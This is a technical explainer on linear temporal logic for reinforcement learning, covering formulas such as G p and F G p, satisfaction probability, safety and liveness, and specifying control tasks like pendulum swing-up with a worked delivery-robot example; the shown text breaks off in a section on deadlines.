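# "Always" and "eventually always": stating safety and persistence in temporal logic for reinforcement learning

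## Background: agents, runs and temporal logic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment that it does not fully know. The designer usually sets the goal through rewards, which are numbers that the agent receives step by step and learns to accumulate. The designer can instead state the goal in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about an endless sequence of steps. The formula G p requires the fact p to hold at every step, F p requires it to hold at some step, and F G p requires it to hold forever from some step on. Given such a formula, the agent looks for a way of acting that maximizes the probability that the formula comes true.

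Temporal logic is older than its use in reinforcement learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* credits the philosopher Arthur Prior with introducing temporal operators. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, adapted a logic of this kind to verify computer programs, including operating systems, which run without end and so never return a final answer to check. Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, traces how these ideas led by 2003 to PSL, an industrial standard language for stating what a system must do.

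Around 2014, researchers began applying the logic to agents that have to learn how their environment behaves, including Fu and Topcu (2014) in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* and Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*. Part of the appeal was that rewards are hard to design by hand. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, describe reward engineering, or encoding a wanted behaviour in numbers, as difficult and present LTL as a way to ease the difficulty. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, explain that rewards work well when every outcome can be measured in one unit, such as time, money or energy, but few people could say how much to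 penalize a robot for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. The numbers also often need changing when the environment changes, even though the task stays the same.

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) lists four uses of temporal logic in reinforcement learning: a language for tasks, a source of rewards, a shaping signal (extra reward that guides learning along the way) and a controller outside the learner. According to *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most standard approaches first convert the formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that tracks progress through the task. All of these uses share the same few definitions.

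### The Markov decision process

The usual model of an agent in its environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). Yang and colleagues define an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

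Take an invented example, a small delivery robot on a paved path with a muddy verge. It has four states and at most two actions in each:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| path | roll | path with probability 0.9, mud with probability 0.1 |
| path | park | bay with probability 0.7, ditch with probability 0.3 |
| mud | roll | path with probability 1 |
| bay | wait | bay with probability 1 |
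| ditch | wait | ditch with probability 1 |

The robot starts on the path. If it rolls, it slips into the mud now and then and comes straight back. If it parks, it either reaches a paved bay or falls into a ditch, and it stays there for good.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies map the current state to an action, or to a probability for each action. "Always roll" and "park at once" are examples. A more general policy may use the whole history of states and actions. Using the history brings no advantage for discounted rewards, which the next paragraphs introduce, but Yang and colleagues point out that the best policy for an LTL formula needs memory in general. For example, a robot that must fetch a parcel and then deliver it may have to turn left at a junction before the pickup and right at the same junction after it. If the state does not record the pickup, the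 policy has to use the history to choose the correct turn.

The MDP and a fixed policy together produce infinite sequences of states, called runs, and determine how probable each set of runs is. In a planning problem, the designer knows the probabilities in the table above, but in a learning problem, the agent has to discover them by acting. Fu and Topcu studied this learning setting.

### Discounted reward

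The usual objective in reinforcement learning gives each run a score by adding up its rewards. Because a run never ends, the plain sum could be infinite, so the designer picks a discount factor γ, a number below 1, and multiplies each later reward by γ once more per step. If R(s) is the reward in state s, a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … earns

R(s₀) + γ R(s₁) + γ² R(s₂) + γ³ R(s₃) + …

Suppose the robot earns 1 at every step on paving (path or bay) and 0 in the mud or the ditch, with γ = 0.9. A run that repeats path, path, mud forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0 + …, which is about 7.01. A run that never leaves the paving earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10.

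The value of a policy is its expected score, the average over its runs weighted by their probabilities. Under "park at once", the robot collects 1 on the path and then has a 0.7 chance of reaching a bay, which is worth 10 from the moment it arrives, so the value is 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 7.3. Let V be the value of "always roll". The robot collects 1 now. One step later, it is either on the path again with probability 0.9, which is worth V, or in the mud with probability 0.1, which is worth nothing at that step and 0.9 V after it. So V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 V + 0.1 × 0.9 V) = 1 + 0.891 V, which gives V ≈ 9.17. This is higher than 7.3, so an agent that maximises this reward will keep rolling.

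Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, describes a version without discounting, in which the agent adds up its rewards until a fixed last step. This version suits tasks with a known end but is less suited to formulas about what holds forever.

### Labels: from states to facts

An LTL formula refers to states only through atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts such as "the wheels are on paving". A labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. With the single proposition p for "on paving", the path and the bay both get the label {p}, and the mud and the ditch both get the empty label ∅. With n propositions there are 2ⁿ possible labels.

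Applying the labelling function to each state of a run gives an infinite sequence of labels, called a trace. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this step explicit by mapping a path s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ … of alternating states and actions to the trace L(s₀) L(s₁) L(s₂) …, where L is the labelling function. The trace omits the actions and any differences between states that share a label, so a formula over p alone cannot distinguish a robot on the path from a robot in the bay. A designer who cares about that difference, or wants to forbid a particular action, must record it in the state and its label.

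### Syntax and semantics

The syntax determines which strings of symbols count as formulas. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses a compact version, in which a stands for any atomic proposition and φ and ψ for any formulas already built:

φ ::= true | a | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and", X means "next", and U means "until". "Or" can be defined using the first two, since "φ or ψ" is equivalent to ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ). Yang and colleagues include "or", F and G directly in their grammar, which makes formulas easier to write but doesn't change what the language can express.

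The semantics determines when a formula holds on an infinite sequence of labels w = w₀ w₁ w₂ …. Write wʲ for what remains of the sequence after its first j labels are gone, so that w⁰ is the whole sequence and w¹ starts one step later. "True" holds on every sequence, and the other rules are these:

| Formula | It holds on w exactly when |
|---|---|
| a | the first label w₀ contains a |
| ¬φ | φ does not hold on w |
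| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ both hold on w |
| X φ | φ holds on w¹ |
| φ U ψ | for some j ≥ 0, ψ holds on wʲ, and φ holds on wᵏ for every k from 0 up to j − 1 |

The first row is easy to misread. A bare proposition concerns only the first label, so the formula p is true of a robot that starts on the paving and spends every later step in the ditch. The designer needs a temporal operator to say anything about later steps.

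The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") requires ψ to hold at some step j and φ to hold at every step before j. ψ must eventually hold, so a sequence on which φ holds forever but ψ never holds does not satisfy the formula. From step j on, φ may be false. If ψ holds at the first step, then j = 0, there are no earlier steps, and φ need not hold at all.

"Eventually" and "always" can both be defined using "until". "Eventually φ", written F φ, is defined as true U φ. Since true holds at every step, the condition on earlier steps is always met, so F φ means that φ holds on wʲ for some j ≥ 0. "Always φ", written G φ, is defined as ¬F ¬φ. This means there is no step at which φ fails, so φ holds on wʲ for every j ≥ 0. Many papers, including Fu and Topcu's, write □ for G and ◇ for F.

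In both definitions j starts at 0, so the present counts. Pnueli chose this convention and noted that it departs from the tense logic he had adapted. As a result, G p fails if p is false in the initial state, and F p holds if p is true there.

The robot's run path, path, mud, repeated forever, makes a good test. Its labels are

{p}, {p}, ∅, {p}, {p}, ∅, …

G p is true if p holds at every step. Here p holds at steps 0 and 1, but the label at step 2 is empty, so G p is false. No later step can change that, and G p would be false even if the robot had touched the mud only once. F p is true if p holds at one or more steps, so step 0 is enough to make it true. Dropping the first two labels leaves ∅, {p}, {p}, ∅, …, on which p is false but F p is still true, because p holds one step later. Such shifted sequences matter when operators are nested, because the outer operator evaluates the inner formula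 from successive steps.

### Satisfaction probability

Yang and colleagues define an objective as any function that assigns a number to each run, subject to a technical condition that makes averages well defined. The value of a policy is the expectation of that number over the policy's runs. Discounted reward is one such function. The LTL objective for a formula is another, which assigns 1 to a run whose labels satisfy the formula and 0 to every other run.

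The average of a quantity that is always 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1. A policy's value is therefore its satisfaction probability, the probability that a run it produces satisfies the formula, and the best policy maximizes this probability. This definition has become standard. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow such formulas, and *PlatoLTL* (2026), a method for training one agent on many formulas, both use it.

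"Park at once" satisfies G p exactly when the robot reaches the bay, which happens with probability 0.7. "Always roll" satisfies G p only if the robot never slips. The probability of not slipping is 0.9 for one roll, about 0.12 for 20 rolls, about 0.005 for 50, and 0 over an infinite run.

| Policy | Expected discounted reward | Probability of satisfying G p |
|---|---|---|
| always roll | 9.17 | 0 |
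| park at once | 7.3 | 0.7 |

The two objectives rank the policies in opposite orders. A robot that always rolls spends ten steps out of eleven on paving in the long run, and the reward pays it for each of them. Under G p all those good steps count for nothing, because almost every run also contains a bad one. Which ranking is right depends on what leaving the paving means. If it costs the owner a wash, the sum of rewards is a sensible measure. If the verge is full of pedestrians, a policy that is certain to leave the paving sooner or later has failed, and a high average is no defence. (It does not follow that no reward could ever lead an agent to satisfy G p, only that the obvious one, a point for each good step, may not.)

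The all-or-nothing score also leaves out differences in timing that a sum of rewards would reflect. A run that breaks G p at step 1 and a run that breaks it at step 1,000,000 both score 0. A run that first satisfies p after a million steps scores 1 for F p, the same as a run that satisfies it immediately, whereas discounting favours the earlier success. A designer who cares about speed has to include it in the formula or add a separate objective.

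Researchers also differ in the probability of satisfaction they require. Fu and Topcu look for a policy whose satisfaction probability is close to the highest the environment allows. Sadigh and colleagues aim first at probability 1, and prove their guarantee for environments where some policy achieves it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines a third requirement, that the probability reach a chosen threshold. The robot's best policy for G p is to park at once, since each roll before parking multiplies the chance of success by 0.9. This policy meets the first requirement and would meet a threshold of 0.6, but no policy here satisfies G p with probability 1.

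## What "always" and "eventually always" mean

The formula F G p is easiest to read from the inside out. Putting F in front of G p requires G p to hold only on what remains of the run after some number of steps. F G p therefore holds exactly when

there is a step t such that p holds at t and at every step after t.

The settling step is the earliest step t from which the condition always holds. Yang and colleagues write F G up for the classic control task of swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there. The formula allows any number of failed swings before the settling step but no fall after it.

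Equivalently, F G p holds exactly when p fails only finitely many times. If p holds from step t on, it can fail only during the first t steps, so it fails at most t times. Conversely, if p fails only finitely many times, either it never fails and holds from the start, or it has a last failure and holds at every step after that.

F G p requires each run to have a settling step, but that step can differ from run to run, and no single upper limit has to hold for all runs. Suppose the delivery robot from the previous section, for which p means "on paving", rolls until it first slips into the mud and then parks as soon as it is back on the path. The first slip comes at step 10 on average, but it comes after step 50 in about one run in 200, and it can come arbitrarily late. The policy still satisfies F G p with probability 0.7, the chance that parking ends in the bay.

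Like F p, F G p sets no deadline. A robot that rolls for n steps and parks at the next opportunity satisfies F G p with probability 0.7, whether n is zero or a million. A robot that never parks satisfies it with probability 0.

A run can satisfy p at nearly every step and still violate F G p. Suppose p fails at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, doubling forever. By step 1,024, p has failed 11 times, about 1% of the steps, and the share shrinks toward zero as the run continues. The run violates F G p because another failure always follows.

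### Comparison with G F p

Swapping the two operators gives a weaker formula. G F p holds when, at every step, p holds either then or later. This means that p holds infinitely often, and p may fail infinitely often too. Here are the four formulas on four sequences, with 1 where p holds and 0 where it fails:

| Sequence | G p | F G p | G F p | F p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 … (p throughout) | true | true | true | true |
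| 0 0 0 1 1 1 … (three failures, then p forever) | false | true | true | true |
| 1 0 1 0 1 0 … (alternating forever) | false | false | true | true |
| 1 0 0 0 0 0 … (p once) | false | false | false | true |

Each formula implies the one to its right:

- If G p holds, then F G p holds with t = 0.
- If F G p holds with settling step t, then from any step j the agent will see p again, at j or at t, whichever is later. So G F p holds.
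- If G F p holds, then at step 0 it already promises that p holds now or later, which is F p.

None of the converses is true. The sequence with three early failures satisfies F G p but not G p, the alternating sequence satisfies G F p but not F G p, and the sequence with p only once satisfies F p but not G F p.

For a fixed policy, these implications mean that the satisfaction probability can only stay the same or rise from left to right:

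| Robot's policy | G p | F G p | G F p | F p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| park at once | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| roll until the first slip, then park | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| always roll | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

F p has probability 1 throughout because the robot starts on paving. The choice between F G p and G F p matters here because "always roll" is the best possible policy for G F p and the worst for F G p. Under that policy, the robot never stops slipping but returns to the path after every slip.

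### Rules for rewriting the formulas

Designers often build a requirement out of smaller ones, which produces formulas with many operators. Most of the rules for simplifying these formulas follow from the fact that F G p has the same truth value at every step of a run. Removing or replacing the first thousand steps can change how many times p fails, but not whether that number is finite.

| Formula | Equivalent to | Reason |
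|---|---|---|
| G F G p | F G p | if F G p holds at one step, it holds at all of them |
| F G F G p | F G p | G F G p reduces to F G p, and a second F adds nothing |
| F G p ∧ F G q | F G (p ∧ q) | from the later of the two settling steps on, both facts hold |
| ¬ F G p | G F ¬p | if the failures are not finite in number, they never stop |

Borzyszkowski's lecture slides on logic for computer scientists, *Logika dla informatyków*, list the first of these laws beside its mirror image, F G F p ≡ G F p. Together with F F p ≡ F p and G G p ≡ G p, these two laws reduce any string of F's and G's in front of p to F p, G p, F G p or G F p.

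"Or" needs more care than "and". F G p implies F G (p ∨ q), but F G (p ∨ q) implies neither F G p nor F G q. Suppose a robot moves back and forth forever between a left bay and a right bay, and is in one of them at every step. It satisfies F G (left ∨ right) but never settles in either bay. If the robot must pick one bay and stay there, the designer should write F G left ∨ F G right.

That disjunction can still be written as a single "eventually always" by using operators about the past, which the LTL grammar above lacks. Manna (2009), in *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5*, gives such an equivalent for F G p ∨ F G q. It requires that, from some step on, either q holds at the current step or p has held at every step from some earlier step where q was false through the previous step.

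The reverse holds for G F. G F (p ∨ q) is equivalent to G F p ∨ G F q, but G F p ∧ G F q does not imply G F (p ∧ q). For example, the shuttling robot visits both bays infinitely often but is never in both at once.

The negation law is easy to get wrong, because "not eventually always up" sounds like "eventually always down". The alternating sequence violates both F G p and F G ¬p. A controller that violates F G up may hold the pendulum up for an hour, drop it, recover, and repeat this forever, rather than leave it hanging.

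### What a finite run can settle

An observer sees only a finite part of an agent's run. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) defines two kinds of finite sequence that are enough to determine whether the whole run satisfies a formula. Every infinite continuation of a good prefix satisfies the formula, and every infinite continuation of a bad prefix violates it.

For G p, any finite sequence in which p fails at least once is a bad prefix. There are no good prefixes, because p could fail at the next step however long it has held. For F p, any finite sequence in which p holds at least once is a good prefix, and there are no bad prefixes. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves more generally that every safety property that some run can violate has a bad prefix, and every "guarantee" property (the class of F p) that some run can satisfy has a good one.

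No finite run can establish or rule out F G p. Any finite run can be extended to satisfy the formula, by having p hold at every later step, or to violate it, by having p fail at every later step. If p means that a pendulum is upright, a pendulum that has stood upright for a million steps could still violate the formula, and one that has never risen could still satisfy it. The same two continuations show that no finite run decides G F p either.

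This matters for monitors, which are programs that read a run as it unfolds and output "true", "false" or "?" (inconclusive). The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that a monitor never has to withdraw a verdict of true or false. They also describe "ugly" prefixes, after which every extension remains inconclusive. For F G p, every finite sequence is ugly, including the empty one, so a monitor would always output "?".

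Some formulas that contain an infinite requirement are a little easier to monitor. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) considers p ∧ G F p. If p fails at the first step, the formula is already false, but if p holds there, every later prefix is ugly. The formula therefore fails the classical standard for monitoring, which allows no ugly prefixes, but meets a weaker one, which requires at least one prefix that is not ugly. F G p fails both standards.

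All this assumes that any continuation is possible. *Runtime Verification* defines its verdicts relative to a known system, so only continuations that the system can produce count. Under this definition, someone who knows the delivery robot's transition table can confirm F G p when the robot enters the bay and refute it when the robot enters the ditch, because it never leaves either one. An observer without the table may watch the robot sit in the bay for a thousand steps and still not know whether it will stay. A learning agent also starts without the table, which limits what it can guarantee.

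### Safety and liveness

Since the 1970s, computer scientists had informally sorted requirements into safety properties ("something bad never happens") and liveness properties ("something good eventually happens"). In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined both exactly, treating a property as a set of infinite sequences.

- P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P.
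- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence has at least one continuation that belongs to P.

G p is a safety property, because a violation can be seen when it happens and can't be undone. F p, G F p and F G p are all liveness properties, because whatever has happened so far, each is satisfied if p holds from then on. "Keep the pendulum up" is a safety requirement if it applies from the first step. If the agent has unlimited time to get the pendulum up, the requirement becomes F G p, which is a liveness property because no single fall violates it.

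Alpern and Schneider point out that a bad thing must happen at an identifiable point, but a good thing may consist of infinitely many events. The good thing in F G p is an endless stretch of p, so no observer can point to the step at which it is complete.

Only the trivial property, which contains every sequence, is both safety and liveness. Many properties are neither, but Alpern and Schneider prove that each one is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, let S contain every sequence whose finite prefixes can all be extended into P, and let L contain P together with everything outside S. S is a safety property, and the only sequences in both S and L are those in P. L is a liveness property because a finite sequence either can be extended into P, which is part of L, or has only extensions outside S, which are also in L.

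The requirement that a robot never leave its yard and eventually stay in its bay, written G yard ∧ F G bay, splits in this way. If the bay is inside the yard, the safety part is G yard, and F G bay can serve as the liveness part. The split is useful because the two parts call for different proofs. Proving G yard means showing that the robot starts in the yard and that no step takes it out. One way to prove F G bay is to find a set of states inside the bay that the robot never leaves once inside, and a measure of distance that keeps shrinking until the robot enters that set.

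However, two liveness properties can conflict. For example, no run satisfies both F G p and F G ¬p. Alpern and Schneider use a pair like this to prove that every property, even a safety property, is the intersection of two liveness properties. A designer who lists several "eventually always" requirements should check that the facts in them can all be true in the same state.

### The persistence class

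The label "liveness" puts F p, G F p and F G p together, although they demand very different things of an agent. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, separate them. They start from a set Φ of finite sequences and ask how many prefixes of an infinite sequence belong to it. If Φ contains the finite sequences that end in a step where p holds, the four possible answers produce the four formulas:

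| Class | Prefixes that must belong to Φ | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| safety | all | G p |
| guarantee | at least one | F p |
| recurrence | infinitely many | G F p |
| persistence | all but finitely many | F G p |

Other choices of Φ produce the other properties in each class. Negation turns safety properties into guarantee properties and persistence properties into recurrence properties, and vice versa.

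Every safety property and every guarantee property is also a recurrence property and a persistence property. To see why G p is a persistence property, let Φ be the set of finite sequences in which p has held at every step so far. Once p fails, all longer prefixes are outside Φ, so if all but finitely many prefixes are in Φ, all of them are. A theorem about persistence properties in this broad sense therefore also applies to G p. F G p belongs to none of the other three classes, and it is harder to turn into an automaton because it is not a recurrence property.

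Requirements that combine recurrence and persistence belong to a larger class, reactivity. Yang and colleagues give the example G F a ∧ F G b, which could describe a robot that always returns to its charger eventually and, from some point on, never leaves the building.

Persistence is rare among the usual requirements for software. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a guide to the temporal logic tool Spot, sorts 55 formula patterns from Dwyer and colleagues (1998) by the narrowest class that fits. Of these, 37 are safety properties, 12 are recurrence properties and only one is a persistence property. Programs usually have to avoid errors or keep answering requests. The requirement to reach a condition and then hold it applies more naturally to a pendulum or a thermostat, so tools and examples from software verification may cover F G p less than a control engineer would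 like.

### Adding and dropping a prefix

Another way to compare the formulas is to ask whether the beginning of a run matters. *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic* (Sistla, 1994) studies two relevant kinds of property. A satisfiable formula expresses an absolute liveness property if adding any finite sequence to the start of a run that satisfies it produces a run that still satisfies it. A formula expresses a stable property if removing any finite prefix from a run that satisfies it leaves a run that still satisfies it. Sistla proves that a satisfiable formula φ expresses absolute liveness exactly when it is equivalent to F φ, and that a formula φ is stable exactly when it is equivalent to G φ.

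| Formula | Absolute liveness (adding a prefix is harmless) | Stable (dropping a prefix is harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| G p | no | yes |
| F p | yes | no |
| F G p | yes | yes |
| G F p | yes | yes |

G p is not absolute liveness because the added prefix may contain a failure. F p is not stable because the dropped prefix may contain the only step at which p held. F G p is both stable and absolute liveness, since F F G p and G F G p are both equivalent to it. Sistla calls properties of this kind fairness properties. The name comes from requirements such as "every process gets its turn infinitely often", but F G p meets the definition without involving turns.

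Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, use this classification to identify formulas that suit an agent with a single, unbroken lifetime. Such an agent cannot restart after a mistake, so its early mistakes remain part of the run on which it is judged. One mistake is enough to violate G p, but the agent can still satisfy F G p after any finite number of them. Kazemi and colleagues also note that putting F in front of any satisfiable formula turns it into an absolute liveness property. Applied to G p, this gives F G p.

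How much this helps depends on the environment. Kazemi and colleagues mostly assume a communicating MDP, where the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. In such an MDP, the best achievable probability for an absolute liveness property is either 0 or 1. The delivery robot's MDP is not communicating, because the bay and the ditch have no exit, and the robot's best probability for F G p is 0.7. If the robot gains an action that takes it from the bay or the ditch back to the path, it can keep trying until it reaches the bay and then wait there, so it satisfies F G p with probability 1. Its best probability for G p is still 0.7, because a single fall into the ditch violates G p.

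Some requirements to settle down are not absolute liveness properties, because their target depends on the start. In an example from Alpern and Schneider, B must eventually hold forever if A holds at first, and must eventually fail forever otherwise. A robot has this kind of requirement if it reads its order at step 0 and must end up in the bay named there. A different order at step 0 would change which bay counts as success.

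### "Persistent" tasks in robotics

Robotics papers often use "persistent" to mean something closer to G F p. Li and Belta (2016), in *A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Method for Persistent Time-Sensitive Tasks*, call a task persistent when it is continuous or cyclic and has no end. Their example is a robot arm on an assembly line that must keep returning to one place to fasten a screw and to another to weld. The formula has the form "always eventually at the screw and always eventually at the weld", with a time limit on each return. An arm that moved to the screw and stayed there would satisfy F G screw but fail the task. Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy calls this kind of property recurrence, and Manna's lecture calls it "response". Because the names vary, the formula is a safer guide to what a paper means.

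## Writing the requirement for a control task

Littman and colleagues wrote five familiar reinforcement-learning tasks as formulas. With simpler names for the propositions, they are:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | move a cart left and right so that the pole hinged on it never falls | G up |
| Mountain car | rock a weak car back and forth until it gets to the top of a hill | F goal |
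| Pendulum swing-up | swing a hanging pendulum upright and keep it there | F G up |
| Taxi | pick up a passenger, then deliver the passenger | F (picked-up ∧ F delivered) |
| Grid with a bad square | reach the goal square without touching the bad one first | ¬bad U goal |

The first three tasks differ in when the agent can win or lose. In cart-pole, the pole starts upright, so the agent can lose at any step, but no step guarantees a win. In mountain car, the agent wins as soon as the car reaches the top, whatever the car does afterwards. In the pendulum task, no single step decides whether the agent wins or loses.

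That makes the pendulum the easiest of the three to get wrong. At least five other formulas sound like descriptions of the task (the arrow in x → y means "if x, then y"):

| Formula | In words | Why it is wrong for the swing-up |
|---|---|---|
| G up | the pendulum is always up | it starts out hanging, so every run fails at step 0 |
| F up | the pendulum is up at some step | one pass through the top is enough, even if the pendulum then hangs forever |
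| G F up | the pendulum keeps coming back up | a pendulum that spins forever satisfies it |
| G (up → G up) | once up, the pendulum stays up | a pendulum that never rises satisfies it |
| ¬up U G up | the first time up is also the last | it rejects a run that overshoots the top once before the agent catches the pendulum |

F G up has none of these faults. Writing G F up is probably the most dangerous mistake in practice, because spinning takes less fine control than balancing and a learning agent could well discover it first.

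### Settling in one place and avoiding another

Most real tasks combine a place to end up with something to stay away from. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard pattern:

(F G goal) ∧ (G ¬trap)

The agent must eventually reach the goal states and stay there forever, and it must never enter a trap state. For a pendulum mounted on a cart with a short rail, this requirement is F G up ∧ G on-rail. The agent may fail to balance the pendulum any finite number of times, but it must never run the cart off the rail.

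The avoidance requirement has to stay outside the F. F G (up ∧ on-rail) requires the cart to be on the rail only from some step on, so it permits any finite number of crashes before then. The "until" formula for the grid, ¬bad U goal, does not forbid the bad square after the agent reaches the goal. The formula ¬trap U G goal closes that gap. If no state is both goal and trap, it is equivalent to the pattern above.

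A run satisfies a conjunction of this kind only if it satisfies both parts. Suppose a policy settles with probability 0.9 and avoids the trap with probability 0.95. The probability that it does both is between 0.85 and 0.9, but we can't tell from that probability alone which part fails more often. Once the agent has touched the trap, no continuation satisfies the formula, so the formula gives it no reason to avoid the trap a second time or to go on to the goal. If touching the trap twice is worse than touching it once, the designer has to express that outside the formula.

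One way around this is to split the requirement into parts with separate rewards. Adalat and Belardinelli (2026), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, specify a version of cart-pole in which the cart must also travel to a target position. They give F G reach_goal a weight of 2 and G balanced a weight of 4. In their method, violating the safety formula, G balanced, blocks all further reward, including the reward for reaching the target. An agent that balances but stops in the wrong place loses only the smaller reward, the one for reaching the target.

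### Choosing between G and F G

The basic rule is to use G p where one violation is unacceptable and F G p where early violations are tolerable as long as they stop. "Never hit a person" has to be G ¬hit, since a robot that hits people and later stops for good would satisfy F G ¬hit. "Keep the room warm" is F G warm if the heating starts in a cold house, because G warm would already be false when the heating comes on. The requirement for the heating task may also include G ¬overheated.

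The requirements G up and F G up differ only if the agent can recover from a fall. Suppose the pole in cart-pole starts upright and can never be raised again once it has fallen. A run then satisfies F G up exactly when it satisfies G up, because a single fall violates both, so a designer who writes F G up does not make the requirement more lenient.

If the designer knows how long the early phase should last, a third option is to write X two hundred times in front of G up, which means "up at step 200 and at every later step". This is a safety property, so an observer can catch a violation when it happens, but it rejects a pendulum that first settles at step 201. If lapses can be allowed to recur forever, as with a battery that runs down and gets recharged, G F charged is enough.

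### Turning measurements into propositions

A proposition is true or false, while a pendulum's sensors report numbers. The designer therefore has to choose thresholds, for example

up = (|θ| ≤ 0.1 and |ω| ≤ 0.5),

where θ is the angle from vertical in radians and ω is the angular speed in radians per second. An angle of 0.1 radians is about 6 degrees. It matters how the angle is measured: a sensor that counts full turns reads 6.28 after one turn, so a pendulum balanced perfectly there would count as down unless the designer subtracts the turn.

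A band that is too tight can make the task impossible. Suppose the motor has only three settings (full left, off and full right), so that even the best controller rocks the pendulum by 0.02 radians either way. With a band of 0.01 radians, the pendulum leaves the band on every swing and F G up is false on every run, even though the pendulum looks balanced. Sensor error can have the same effect. A band that is too wide permits poor balancing, because all states inside it count equally. If the motor is strong enough, an agent can satisfy F G up by holding the pendulum at a permanent lean near the edge of the band.

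Leaving out speed causes a subtler problem, because many states then count as "up" even though the agent cannot hold them. A pendulum crossing the top at 2 radians per second is inside the angle band but leaves it 0.05 seconds later. To stop it within 0.1 radians, the motor would have to slow it by 2²/(2 × 0.1) = 20 radians per second squared. If the motor can manage only 2 radians per second squared after allowing for gravity, the highest speed it can stop from the centre of the band is √(2 × 2 × 0.1), or about 0.63 radians per second. A speed limit of 0.5 radians per second therefore removes many of the states the agent cannot hold, but not all of them, because a pendulum at the edge of the band and moving outward will leave it at any speed.

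Omitting a speed limit matters less for F G up than for related formulas, because a pendulum that stays within 0.1 radians of vertical forever cannot keep moving fast in one direction. But a pendulum that swings quickly through vertical satisfies F up, and it also passes a test that checks only the end of a run if it is near vertical at that moment. A speed limit can also be too strict. An agent has to move to correct a shove, and under a very low limit, that correction would be a failure.

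Adalat and Belardinelli's labels for cart-pole illustrate several of these decisions. The Boolean label "balanced" is true when the pole's angle is at most 0.209 (about 12 degrees), and "reach_goal" is true when the cart is within 0.1 of position 2. Neither label depends on speed, so a cart that races past the target with its pole leaning 11 degrees gets both. They also define a graded version of reach_goal, the cart's position divided by 2. This value is no lower at position 2.3 than at position 2, but the Boolean label is false at 2.3, so the two versions can imply different places for the agent to stop.

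The agent's run contains only the moments at which the controller takes a reading. At 20 readings a second, a pendulum turning at 8 radians per second moves 0.4 radians between readings, so it can cross a band 0.2 radians wide without being recorded inside it. This only delays success for F up, but it is a safety problem for G ¬trap, because an arm could swing through a thin obstacle between two readings without "trap" ever being true. The designer can prevent this by making the labelled region wider than the farthest the arm can move between readings.

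### Noise that never stops

Even a well-chosen band may not help if random disturbances can always push the agent out of it. Suppose a balanced pendulum has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving the band at each step, whatever happened before. The probability that it stays in for n steps is 0.9999ⁿ:

| Steps | Time at 50 steps per second | Probability of never leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 seconds | 0.951 |
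| 10,000 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 0.368 |
| 100,000 | 33 minutes | 0.00005 |
| infinitely many | forever | 0 |

This controller succeeds in 19 out of 20 ten-second tests, but its probability of satisfying `G up` from a balanced start is 0.

F G up still has probability 0, even if the agent swings the pendulum back up after every fall. The formula requires one of the pendulum's visits to the band to last forever. Each visit has probability 0 of doing so, and there are only countably many visits, so the probability that any of them lasts forever is also 0. G F up, by contrast, has probability 1, because the pendulum always comes back.

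If every policy faces noise of this kind, every policy scores 0 for F G up. For example, one controller might keep the pendulum up for 10,000 steps on average before it falls, then need 50 steps to recover, so the pendulum is up 99.5% of the time. A second might keep it up for only 100 steps on average and also need 50 to recover, so the pendulum is up 67% of the time. A third might leave the motor off. All three are optimal for F G up, including the one that does nothing.

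The result assumes that the chance of leaving does not shrink toward zero. If the chance at step n were 1/n², starting from n = 2, the pendulum would stay up forever with probability 1/2. A fixed policy that depends only on the current state of a finite MDP cannot improve in this way, because its chance of leaving from any given state never changes.

It also depends on the noise being unbounded. A common model draws each disturbance from a normal distribution, which gives a small probability to arbitrarily large disturbances, including ones that no laboratory could produce. If the designer caps the disturbances at a level that the motor can correct, there may be a set of states inside the band that the agent never has to leave, and F G up can then have probability 1. Whether the cap is realistic depends on the machine. F G up requires the agent to stay in the band forever once it has settled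 there, and over a long enough time bearings wear out and the power fails.

### Deadlines and finite runs

Where noise makes "forever" unreachable, the designer can ask for less. Signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for measurements that change over continuous time, attaches time limits to the operators. "Get up within 5 seconds and hold for 10" becomes

F[0,5] G[0,10] up,

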